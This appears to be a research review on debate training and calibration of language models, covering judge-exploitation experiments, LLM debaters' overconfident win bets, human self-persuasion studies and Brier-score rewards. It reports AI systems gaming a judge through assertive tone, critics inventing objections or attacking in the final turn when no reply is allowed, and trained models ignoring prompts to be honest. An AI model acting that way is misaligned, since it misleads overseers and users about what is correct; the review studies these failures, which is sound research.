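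$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge accepts *a* right answers and rejects *b* of them, and it accepts *c* wrong answers and rejects *d* of them. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after some training:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's reward | MCC |
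|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| After | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

Alice has not improved at mathematics, but the judge now accepts 92% of her answers. If we treat the share of favorable votes as the judge's confidence in her, the judge has become overconfident by 22 percentage points. In the real experiment, the MCC fell steadily under single-advocate training but took much longer to decline under debate.

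Part of that difference could come from slower learning. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore had less training per step to discover the judge's weaknesses. Training a single advocate at the same slower pace would show how much this mattered.

### Alice's tone

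As single-advocate training went on, Alice wrote in more authoritative language, relied heavily on shortcuts, and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Kenton and colleagues found that these habits were associated with high rewards for wrong answers. After 30% of the training, about 90% of Alice's solutions used the same tactic, which influenced the judge without improving the mathematics. The judge also became less careful, as its evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and it accepted claims that Alice had not justified.

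The paper uses one counting problem specifically to illustrate overconfidence. A boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in numerical order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 then goes on top. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch too, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can come at any of *k* + 1 points in the order or be absent from it, so the correct total is

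$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

Alice called the derivation easy and wrote "Confident. I'm right." in a solution that was wrong, and the judge accepted it. This assertive wording doesn't show how likely the model thought the answer was to be right, because Alice was writing for a judge whose votes determined the reward.

Late in debate training, Alice did not show the same exploitative habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a partly automated reading of the transcripts. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which kinds of exploitation debate prevents.

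### Critics who stop conceding

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, because his reward was proportional to his share of the judge's votes. Suppose Alice's solution is correct, and the judge gives Bob 5% of the votes if he concedes and 15% if he objects. Objecting triples his reward, even though he will almost certainly lose the majority. Conceding would give him a higher reward only if objecting made the judge trust Alice more.

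The default prompt told Bob to be an honest broker, to confirm correct solutions, and to avoid misleading the judge. An alternative prompt told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way with both prompts, so the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest.

The same thing happened when the researchers told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. She did so at first, but she learned during training to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as usual. A developer who tells a model to express its doubts should therefore not expect it to keep following that instruction after training if expressing doubt loses votes.

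Two critiques from late in training show how this can affect Bob's tone. In one, Bob correctly pointed out that Alice had used an impossible value in an optimization problem. In the other, he invented an objection to her correct solution to a logarithm problem. In both, he claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error." Training may not have caused him to use that phrase, since it comes from his prompt, but a reader couldn't tell from the wording which objection was sound, whereas the judge could because it checked the algebra.

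With a limit of 150 words, the longest that Kenton and colleagues used in their main comparison, Bob became more aggressive and used more bold text and emphatic language. In a blog post about the work, they add that he also wrote in capitals and called flaws catastrophic and irrefutable. They call this apparent exploitation of the judge one of the main drawbacks of their method.

The emphasis game predicts that both players will become emphatic if the judge favors whoever sounds surer. This happened most clearly in a version of the experiment with a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. Bob relied mainly on bluffs, some of which misstated what Alice had written. When Alice could reply, her replies also became emphatic and accusatory.

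Even so, with the weaker judge, Alice's first answers were most accurate when she could reply to Bob, less accurate when only Bob could respond, and least accurate without Bob. With the reply, her accuracy nearly matched that of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Debate can therefore make a model's first answers more accurate while training it to sound surer than the evidence allows later in the debate.

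Bob's bad critiques don't seem to come from an inability to recognize good solutions. In a separate experiment, the researchers used an answer key to reward Bob for saying correctly whether Alice was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. He learned much more slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy. The experiment shows that the model could learn to tell right from wrong solutions, but not whether a critic trained in debate still recognizes its own false objections. The test that Wei and colleagues used, which asked prosecutors whether their own fabricated claims were true, would help answer that.

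### Word limits and draws

The debates worked only because the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. They used limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which did not apply to Bob's private reasoning. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques grew longer and Bob soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

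These limits kept the game balanced, but they don't directly make Bob's language match his evidence. They might make the mismatch worse, since qualifying a claim takes up words that he could use for criticism. The researchers also worry that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws did no better than single-advocate training, and some did worse. Allowing draws might discourage overclaiming because a critic who finds no flaw would not have to invent one.

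Allowing draws doesn't necessarily reward honesty. If a draw gave each player 0.5 and Bob expected perhaps 0.1 from objecting to a correct solution, he would gain by persuading the judge that the matter is unclear, even if he knew it wasn't. Alice would have the same reason to seek a draw whenever she suspected that her answer was wrong. These early results don't rule out that a different payoff for draws could work.

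### A judge who rejects correct answers

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time and reached a less favorable conclusion. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with unfounded critiques, and this got worse over training.

The solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker of two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. With this judge, debate produced more accurate solvers than single-advocate training, but less accurate ones than training on verifiable rewards. The critics learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not the solutions were correct. In the longer version of the debate, some critics first wrote that a solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge's verdicts became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mainly because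 it rejected more correct solutions. These results come from a single random seed.

It may seem odd that a solver can improve while the judge gets worse. But the solver learns from the *difference* between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose 80% of the solver's answers are right, and the critic's attacks change the judge as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| | Before | After |
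|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 50% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 82% | 51% |
| Solver's gain from being right | 40 points | 35 points |

The judge's verdicts are now barely more accurate than chance, but the solver still has almost as much incentive to be correct as before.

The two teams saw similar critics but judged them by different standards. Kenton and colleagues compared Bob to a highly motivated defense attorney and considered the debate to be working as intended if Alice's first answer is correct, even if Bob lies. The other team agreed that this could be acceptable if only the solver's answer matters, but it considered the unfounded critiques perhaps its most important finding. It blamed the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last.

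The experiments also differed in ways that affect the comparison. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge stayed fairly reliable, and the single advocate's accuracy peaked and then fell, so there was a decline that debate could prevent. In the other experiment, accuracy improved throughout training with every method, including single-advocate training. The problems there were also easier. Kenton and colleagues say that the starting model could already solve most of them, and suggest that this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens.

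The word limits probably matter as well. When Kenton and colleagues removed them, critics dominated the game, so their results don't really contradict the other team's. Both sets of results suggest that an unrestricted critic learns to win votes with bad arguments, which may or may not make the solver worse.

### Whether the critic needs training

If a critic works just as well without training, developers could avoid teaching a model to make unfounded attacks. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested this using best-of-*N* sampling instead of training any models. This method has a model write many responses and keeps the one with the best score, which imitates some of the effects of training on that score.

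For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. The group could then vary how strongly it selected each player's responses. If we rank *N* solutions from worst to best and draw *n* of them at random, with replacement, the best one drawn will be the solution with rank *k* with probability

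$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

If we draw one of 50 solutions at random, we have a 2% chance of getting the one the judge rates highest. If we draw ten and keep the judge's top-rated one, the chance rises to about 18%. Critiques are instead selected for lowering the judge's confidence in the solution.

The main tests covered 28 questions in programming, formal mathematical proof, and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, using best-of-*N* sampling to select the solutions that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy, so this method could reproduce the problem of solutions exploiting the judge. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the strongest critiques helped almost no more than using ordinary ones. Allowing replies to the critic improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

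Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary experiments that critics that did not train alongside Alice were no better than no critic, and they concluded that both players must train together. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions applies far less optimization pressure than a long training run, in which Alice has time to learn the weaknesses of a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also says it can't tell from its results whether a stronger critic helps, because sampling noise could hide small gains.

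The group's critics could not reason privately, so they often listed several supposed flaws, realized that these weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. The group noticed that by then the judge had become suspicious of them. A judge has some reason to distrust a critic that keeps making mistakes. But if training rewarded critics based on this judge's verdicts, it would discourage them from openly withdrawing mistaken claims.

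### What reaches the user

Users might never see Bob's exaggerations. Kenton and colleagues point out that a deployed model would give only Alice's first answer, and that the critique exists only to make the reward more accurate. On this view, an unfounded critique is a problem only if it misleads the judge so badly that Alice's answers get worse.

This is a strong reply to the worry about Bob's *text*, but it leaves two ways for overconfidence to reach the user.

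One way the training could encourage overconfidence is through Alice's first answer, which is also trained on the judge's votes. Her prompt asks for a solution robust enough to withstand scrutiny, and Kenton and colleagues say that the game requires her original solution to be overwhelmingly convincing. The judge votes only on whether the final answer is correct and is instructed to ignore persuasive language, so a wrong answer loses whether it is cautious or confident. In the exposure model, a penalty that doesn't depend on confidence gives a player no reason to hedge. If confident wording makes the judge even slightly more likely to vote that an answer is correct, despite its instructions, Alice does best by always sounding certain.

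Bob's training also affects Alice through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The two share weights, so every update that teaches Bob to attack a correct solution also changes the model that writes Alice's answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. Separate weights would avoid this but would require twice the memory.

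Bob's habits may not spread to other roles, even though the roles share weights. The prompt tells the model which role it is playing, so it may learn to be emphatic only as Bob. Alice's late solutions give this some support, since they did not show the exploitation that appeared under single-advocate training. But the researchers observed her on the same kind of problem she had trained on, with a prompt that named her role. Reviewing a user's essay or checking a proof is much closer to Bob's task, so the model might emphatically report a flaw in work that has none.

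Habits that persuade a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained with verifiable rewards improved on those problems but lost much of the gain on new ones. The reward from a judge carried over better. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If an assertive tone helps to win votes, it could carry over in the same way.

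### The solver's missing calibration score

None of these experiments shows whether debate makes a solver overconfident in the strict sense of being more confident than its accuracy warrants. Arnesen and colleagues calibrated their judge but measured the debaters by their win rates and the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues report Alice's accuracy, her reward, and the judge's reliability, but don't compare her confidence with how often she is right. Arcadia Alignment did not change any model's weights, so its experiment can't show how training affects calibration.

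If Alice claimed to be certain of every answer at peak accuracy, it would be overconfident by 27.4 points after single-advocate training, 25.3 after debate, and 22.7 after training with verifiable rewards. Debate would then produce slightly less overconfidence than single-advocate training because more of Alice's answers are right, and the gap would widen as the single advocate's accuracy declined. These rough estimates assume that Alice is equally confident after all three methods, which nobody has checked.

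The mathematics experiment would make such a check fairly easy, because the researchers have an answer key and models from different stages of training. They could ask each version for the probability that an answer is correct, first as Alice, then as Bob judging someone else's solution, and finally with no role. The model trained with verifiable rewards could again serve as a baseline. The comparison should use sets of problems on which the models are about equally accurate, to rule out the hard-easy effect.

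## How sure models and people become when they argue a side

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured confidence in finished models rather than in models trained to debate. During each debate, both sides were asked how likely they were to win. On average, the models were far too confident from the start and became more confident as the debate went on. People who argue a randomly assigned side also come to favor it, but much less strongly.

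### Ten models bet on themselves

Between February and May 2025, Prasad and Nguyen had ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate six policy motions. One was that the G20 countries should join a single carbon market instead of each setting its own carbon tax. Each model wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two sides wrote at the same time, so each could read only the other's earlier speeches. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in private notes.

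In the main version, two different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself, and the prompt said the copy was equally competent. In one of these three, the prompt also said the chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, both sides could see the bets. Each version had 60 debates. The last two columns of the table give the number of debates in which both closing bets were above 50% and above 75%, respectively.

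| Version | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both above 50% | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 60 | 37 |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 57 | 21 |
| Copies, public bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 56 | 20 |
| Copies, stated odds of 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 37 | 0 |

Some of the published summary figures don't match the detailed ones. One table gives 72.9% as the average opening bet across all four versions, but that is the figure for different models alone. The average of all 480 opening bets is 62.6%. The text also gives 61.7% as the share of all debates in which both sides finished above 50%, but the detailed counts add up to 87.5%.

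Models differed widely. Against different opponents, QwQ-32B's confidence rose from 78.8% to 92.8%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's barely changed, from 65.4% to 64.0%. When the prompt stated the odds, o3-mini bet exactly 50% in every opening and closing round. About half of the overall rise in that version came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which opened at 36.3% and 43.3%. Part of their rise was therefore a correction toward 50%, although both ended above it.

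### Overconfidence without a verdict

In a debate with one winner and one loser, we can measure overconfidence without knowing who won. Write $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the two bets as probabilities, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The average overconfidence of the two debaters is

$$\frac{c_A + c_B}{2} - \frac{w_A + w_B}{2} = \frac{c_A + c_B - 1}{2}$$

Because $w_A + w_B$ is always 1, average overconfidence doesn't depend on who wins. Calibrated bets by the two sides would average 50% over many debates. In debates between different models, closing bets averaged 83.3%, so these models were overconfident by 33.3 percentage points on average. Their expected calibration error (ECE) must be at least 0.33, since it can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

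Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible for both sides to have more than a 75% chance of winning. That is true, but two well-calibrated debaters could still both bet above 75% in a single debate. Each bets just after writing a speech that the other hasn't read, so both may have some reason for optimism. But if they were calibrated, both would be pessimistic in some other debates, and their bets would average 50% overall. Both sides' final bets were 50% or below in only 15 of the 240 debates, and 14 of those were in the version that stated the odds.

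When a model debates an identical copy of itself, one side may still have better odds. A panel of AI judges gave the opposition the win in 71.7% of the debates between different models. If the motions themselves favored the opposition that much, a copy on that side could reasonably bet about 70%, but the other copy should bet about 30%, so the average would still be 50%.

The calculation can't show whether debaters who bet more were more likely to win. That would require reliable verdicts, and the panel's six judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of debates. Prasad and Nguyen therefore did not base their main findings on the panel, and the AUROC of the bets, which would measure how well they separated winners from losers, is unknown.

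### Why the bets rose

A calibrated debater's confidence might rise or fall during a debate, but these changes should cancel out over many debates. Here, average confidence rose by about 10 points in every version except the one that stated the odds, where it rose by 7.

The speech instructions may explain some of this. For the rebuttal, the model had to list weak points in its own case, but it also had to fill in sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win." That text was in its context when it placed its bet. One check would be to show the same speeches to a copy of the model that hadn't written them and ask which side would win. If its estimates stayed near 50%, the rise probably came from writing the speeches.

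In another test with a similar result, Prasad and Nguyen asked models debating copies of themselves to think about why the opponent could win as well as why they would win themselves. Their bets rose by only 3 points during the debate, from 67.0% to 70.1%. The models still finished 20 points overconfident, because the prompt did not lower their opening bets. Another prompt described the opponent as highly skilled, though it was again a copy. Opening bets averaged 63.9%, almost the same as against an opponent described as an equal.

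The bets may also have measured something other than belief. Prasad and Nguyen had another model check the bets against the private notes, and its instructions say that the winner receives both its own bet and the opponent's, while the loser forfeits its bet. Suppose a debater bets *b*, the opponent bets *o*, and the debater's chance of winning is *p*. If the winner's own bet counts as profit, the average gain is

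$$p(b + o) - (1-p)b = (2p-1)b + po$$

This is linear in *b*, so a debater with a 51% chance of winning should bet everything. If the winner only gets its own bet back, the average gain is *po* − (1 − *p*)*b*, and the best bet is zero. Neither is a proper scoring rule. But it is unclear whether the debaters acted on these rules, and their notes suggest that they mostly bet their estimated chance of winning. Only 40% to 50% of the notes contained a number, and in those cases the bet differed from it 9% to 20% of the time, depending on the version.

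The effect of making the bets public is also unclear. Opening bets averaged 63.5% in the public version and 64.1% in the private one. But the prompt printed for the public version includes a sentence stating that the odds are exactly 50%, which the description of that version leaves out. If the models received that sentence, the public bets should be compared with those in the private version that also stated the odds, which averaged 50.0%. The models would then have bet 13.5 points more when their opponent could see the bet, which looks like bluffing.

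### What the bets leave open

Prasad and Nguyen did not train these models to win debates, so the bets only show how a debate prompt affects models with ordinary training. Collecting the same bets before and after debate training would test whether rewarding wins makes the overconfidence worse.

Confidence in winning is also different from confidence in being right. A lawyer can expect to win a case while thinking the client is guilty. A model might give itself an 80% chance of winning when arguing for the carbon market, but call the same policy a mistake in a neutral conversation. The motions have no known correct answers, so nobody can check a model's confidence in being right against the truth.

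The models also never received a verdict. In the exposure model, an opponent lowers confidence by revealing errors to a judge, who then withholds reward. These debaters faced only the opponent's criticism, which did not reduce their confidence by itself, so any restraint in debate training would probably have to come from the judge's votes.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) reports a similar result for questions with correct answers. Two models debated questions about cause and effect and were told to be confident. A model that kept its answer after criticism was no less confident than before. Models conceded more often when their opponent was more confident, but it is unclear whether confident critiques were better or the stated confidence was persuasive. Still, in 577 cases the debate corrected a first speaker that had given a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence.

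### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the betting experiment with models from 2026. Related tests suggest that newer models still overestimate themselves, at least on some tasks.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of them. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, about the same as the gap between those percentages, so the model was overconfident at practically every level of stated confidence. It still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to resolve.

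Part of that gap probably comes from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates are noisy, the problems it put above 50% will include many that it overrated, while those it underrated will tend to fall below 50% and be left out of the test. The experiment also had no opponent and no assigned side.

Models can also become more confident without an opponent. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), several models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Newer and larger models were typically no better at estimating their own success, though overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models. The rising bets may therefore reflect a general tendency for models to become more confident as they build on their own earlier text.

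Some models also overrate their work when they compare finished answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers better than other models' answers 73% of the time, but they were actually better 66% of the time. Weaker models underestimated how often their own answers were better. DeepSeek-V3's overestimate of 7 points is much smaller than the debaters' 33, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to arguing.

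### People who argue an assigned side

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. These tournaments assign sides at random, so an average difference between the two sides' beliefs must come from the assignment. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after hearing the motion. They filled in one survey just before the debate and another after it, before learning the result.

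The surveys measured three things:

- *Factual beliefs.* Debaters gave the probability of a statement that would help one side, such as that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area.
- *Confidence.* They gave the probability that their motion's supporters would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms. This measures faith in the case and leaves out the debater's own skill.
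- *Attitudes.* They divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

For the first two, the researchers set each debater's chance of winning a prize by the Brier reward, the proper scoring rule described earlier.

The table shows how much more a motion's supporters leaned toward it than its opponents did. It includes confidence only for the online tournaments, because confidence was not measured after the debate in the other two.

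| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence, online | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Attitudes, in steps of a nine-step scale | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The gaps in factual beliefs and confidence appeared within 15 minutes of preparation, and an hour of opposing arguments did not clearly close them. The gap in attitudes was small and became statistically significant only after the debate. None of the three gaps changed by a statistically significant amount during the debate. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80% as large as it had been after the debate.

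We can roughly compare the debaters' confidence with the models' bets by adding up the two sides' confidence in their own case. If supporters give their side 6.9 points more than opponents give it, the sum is about 107%. For the closing bets between different models, it was about 167%. But the models were also betting on their own performance. In a 2007 study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, American college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, or 130% for two sides. Much of people's overconfidence in debate may therefore be about their own ability more than the case they have to argue.

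The debaters did listen to each other. At the online tournaments, the number of arguments they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Debating also narrowed the gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the assigned sides stayed apart because debating kept reinforcing the assignment, while many people were arguing against their own politics.

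One-sided preparation seems to be part of the cause. Before the debate, debaters had thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the effect on confidence and 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. The debaters knew their sides had been assigned at random, but they apparently didn't allow for having looked mostly for arguments on their own side.

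Stronger incentives for accuracy didn't clearly help. The gap in confidence was about 5 points with a prize of 50 euros and 9 points with a prize of 5 euros, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in factual beliefs did not shrink. A proper scoring rule corrects a sincere mistake only if people can work out that they are mistaken.

Believing one's own case might help to win. Debaters whose beliefs already fitted their side received slightly higher scores, though the evidence is weak. *Persuasion and Self Persuasion* (2020), by Schwardmann and van der Weele, describes laboratory work in which people became more confident about their results on an intellectual test when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. Greater confidence also made them more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own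 Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar result for models. If conviction wins votes, rewarding models for winning would favor conviction whether or not the evidence supports it.

### How people judge a confident speaker

Whether confidence helps win an argument depends on the judge, and people often treat it as a sign of accuracy. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that listeners assume a confident speaker is likely to be right until they learn how well the speaker's confidence matches the facts, and then rely on that instead.

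Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, ran two experiments on how college students judge witnesses' credibility. In the second, according to *The Psychologist*, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and the students at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible.

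This supports an important assumption of the exposure model, that a mistake harms a speaker more if the speaker was confident about it. The harm can also spread to other claims, as when an error about the witness's day reduced trust in the evidence about the accident. Debaters therefore have a reason to hedge minor claims too, and their opponents have a reason to look for small errors that have little to do with the question.

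The students, however, knew for certain that both witnesses had made a mistake. A debate judge usually has only the opponent's claim that a debater made one, and a confident denial may sound as credible as the criticism. The judge must also be able to use information about calibration. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults gave less credit to people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not. The model judges in the earlier sections, some of which penalized hedged answers even when the answers were correct, may not use this information the way adults do.

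Wixted and Wells (2017) describe police lineups in which every person was a suspect. A witness might hesitantly pick one, and an officer might then say that the choice was right. This approval added no evidence, but by the trial the witness could be honestly mistaken and very confident. The jury, which never saw the hesitation, could convict on that confidence alone. Debate training could do something similar if a judge's favorable votes made a model surer of a wrong answer and a later user saw only the confident answer.

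### From people to trained models

These studies of people are evidence about model training only by analogy. A tournament debater argues one side after a few minutes of preparation and cares about doing well, whereas a model trains on thousands of debates. Training could create habits that shift confidence by much more than a few points, or the judge's penalties could remove those habits.

Human judges also remember confident mistakes. A witness who makes one loses credibility for the rest of the trial, and an expert may lose it for years. In the debate-training experiments, the judge scores each debate separately. Tenney and colleagues' result would apply more directly to these experiments if the judge could see how often the same model's confident claims had turned out wrong.

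Debating experience is probably the closest human counterpart to training a model to win arguments. The gap in factual beliefs was about half as large among more experienced debaters as among less experienced ones, but the gap in confidence was no smaller. Even after arguing many motions from both sides and hearing many verdicts, experienced debaters were as ready as beginners to think that the side they had just drawn was the stronger one. Experience was not randomly assigned, so people who keep debating may differ from those who don't.

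## Rewards designed to keep confidence honest

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model overconfident. Keeping the training algorithm but changing the reward can make the model's stated confidence much better calibrated. But the new reward needs some information about which answers are right, and the quality of that information limits how well each method works.

### Correcting a biased reward model

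Leng and colleagues tried two ways to stop reward models from favoring high confidence scores on bad replies. Neither uses correct answers.

One way is to retrain the reward model. The researchers took pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply and, as in their test of reward models, made one copy of each reply with a high score *h* and one with a low score *l*. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model to minimize the average of

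$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c,h)-R(x,y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_r,l)-R(x,y_r,h)\bigr)$$

The left term shrinks when the chosen reply gets a higher reward with a high confidence score than with a low one, and the right term shrinks when the rejected reply gets a higher reward with a low confidence score than with a high one. The preference labels determine which reply is treated as correct.

The other way leaves the reward model alone but removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the reply. Call the resulting reward $\hat r$ and the running average of recent rewards $\bar r$. With stated confidence *s* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

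$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A reply that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. A reply that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. This method treats a reply as right if it scores above the average, so it may count a good answer as wrong when the prompt usually earns low rewards.

The table averages the results for Llama-3-8B, answering without written reasoning, over the six datasets described earlier.

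| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, ordinary reward model | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, retrained reward model | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, adjusted reward | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

Retraining the reward model, while keeping the prompts and the algorithm the same, lowered average ECE from 0.459 to 0.375 and hardly changed accuracy. Scores on two tests of general conversation and problem solving also stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

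The confidence scores remained a poor guide to which answers were wrong, since AUROC stayed close to 0.5. For example, after PPO with a retrained reward model, Mistral-7B had an ECE of only 0.011 on SciQ but an AUROC of 0.51.

The formulas suggest this is because neither method specifically rewards a model for reporting 70% when it has a 70% chance of being right. The adjusted reward changes linearly with *s*, so a model that expects to beat the average, even narrowly, gets the highest reward by stating full confidence. The retrained reward model was trained only on scores near the two ends of the scale.

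Preference labels can still help a model separate right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues added the two confidence terms to the DPO loss and used it to further train a DPO-trained Mistral-7B. As a control, they continued ordinary DPO on the same pairs. Without written reasoning, both models averaged 56.4% accuracy, but the confidence terms lowered average ECE from 0.325 to 0.264 and raised average AUROC from 0.541 to 0.609.

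### Adding a scoring rule to correctness

With a real answer key, the reward can compare stated confidence directly with the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence *q*. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the derivation given earlier for the Brier score makes the average reward

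$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which earns it a reward of *p*². This reward grows with *p*, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the dataset's answer. They then tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and everyday knowledge.

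| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right or wrong, minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward worsened calibration on the other datasets, where accuracy barely moved. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, suggests that average confidence there rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. The hard-easy effect can't explain this, because the questions hadn't become harder for the model. So a model can become more overconfident even when its reward involves no judge or listener.

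Subtracting the Brier score from the reward prevented most of the damage to calibration. Damani and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and their model's stated confidence still became well calibrated on HotpotQA.

They had also prompted this model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number. To see how much the prompt contributed, they gave the same instruction to the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the model trained with the Brier score, its ECE rose only to 0.09. The reward seems to matter far more than the prompted analysis. A stricter test would also train a model to write the analysis and the number without rewarding their accuracy.

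On unfamiliar questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was still high, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

The gain may also cost some accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the comparison on three models, which they trained on mathematics problems with known answers. These are their averages on six sets of mathematics problems:

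| Model | Accuracy, right or wrong | Accuracy, with Brier score | ECE, right or wrong | ECE, with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

On questions outside mathematics, training with the Brier score roughly halved ECE for all three models and raised accuracy for two of them. The Llama model lost seven points on mathematics, but this doesn't contradict the formula, which identifies the best behavior and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

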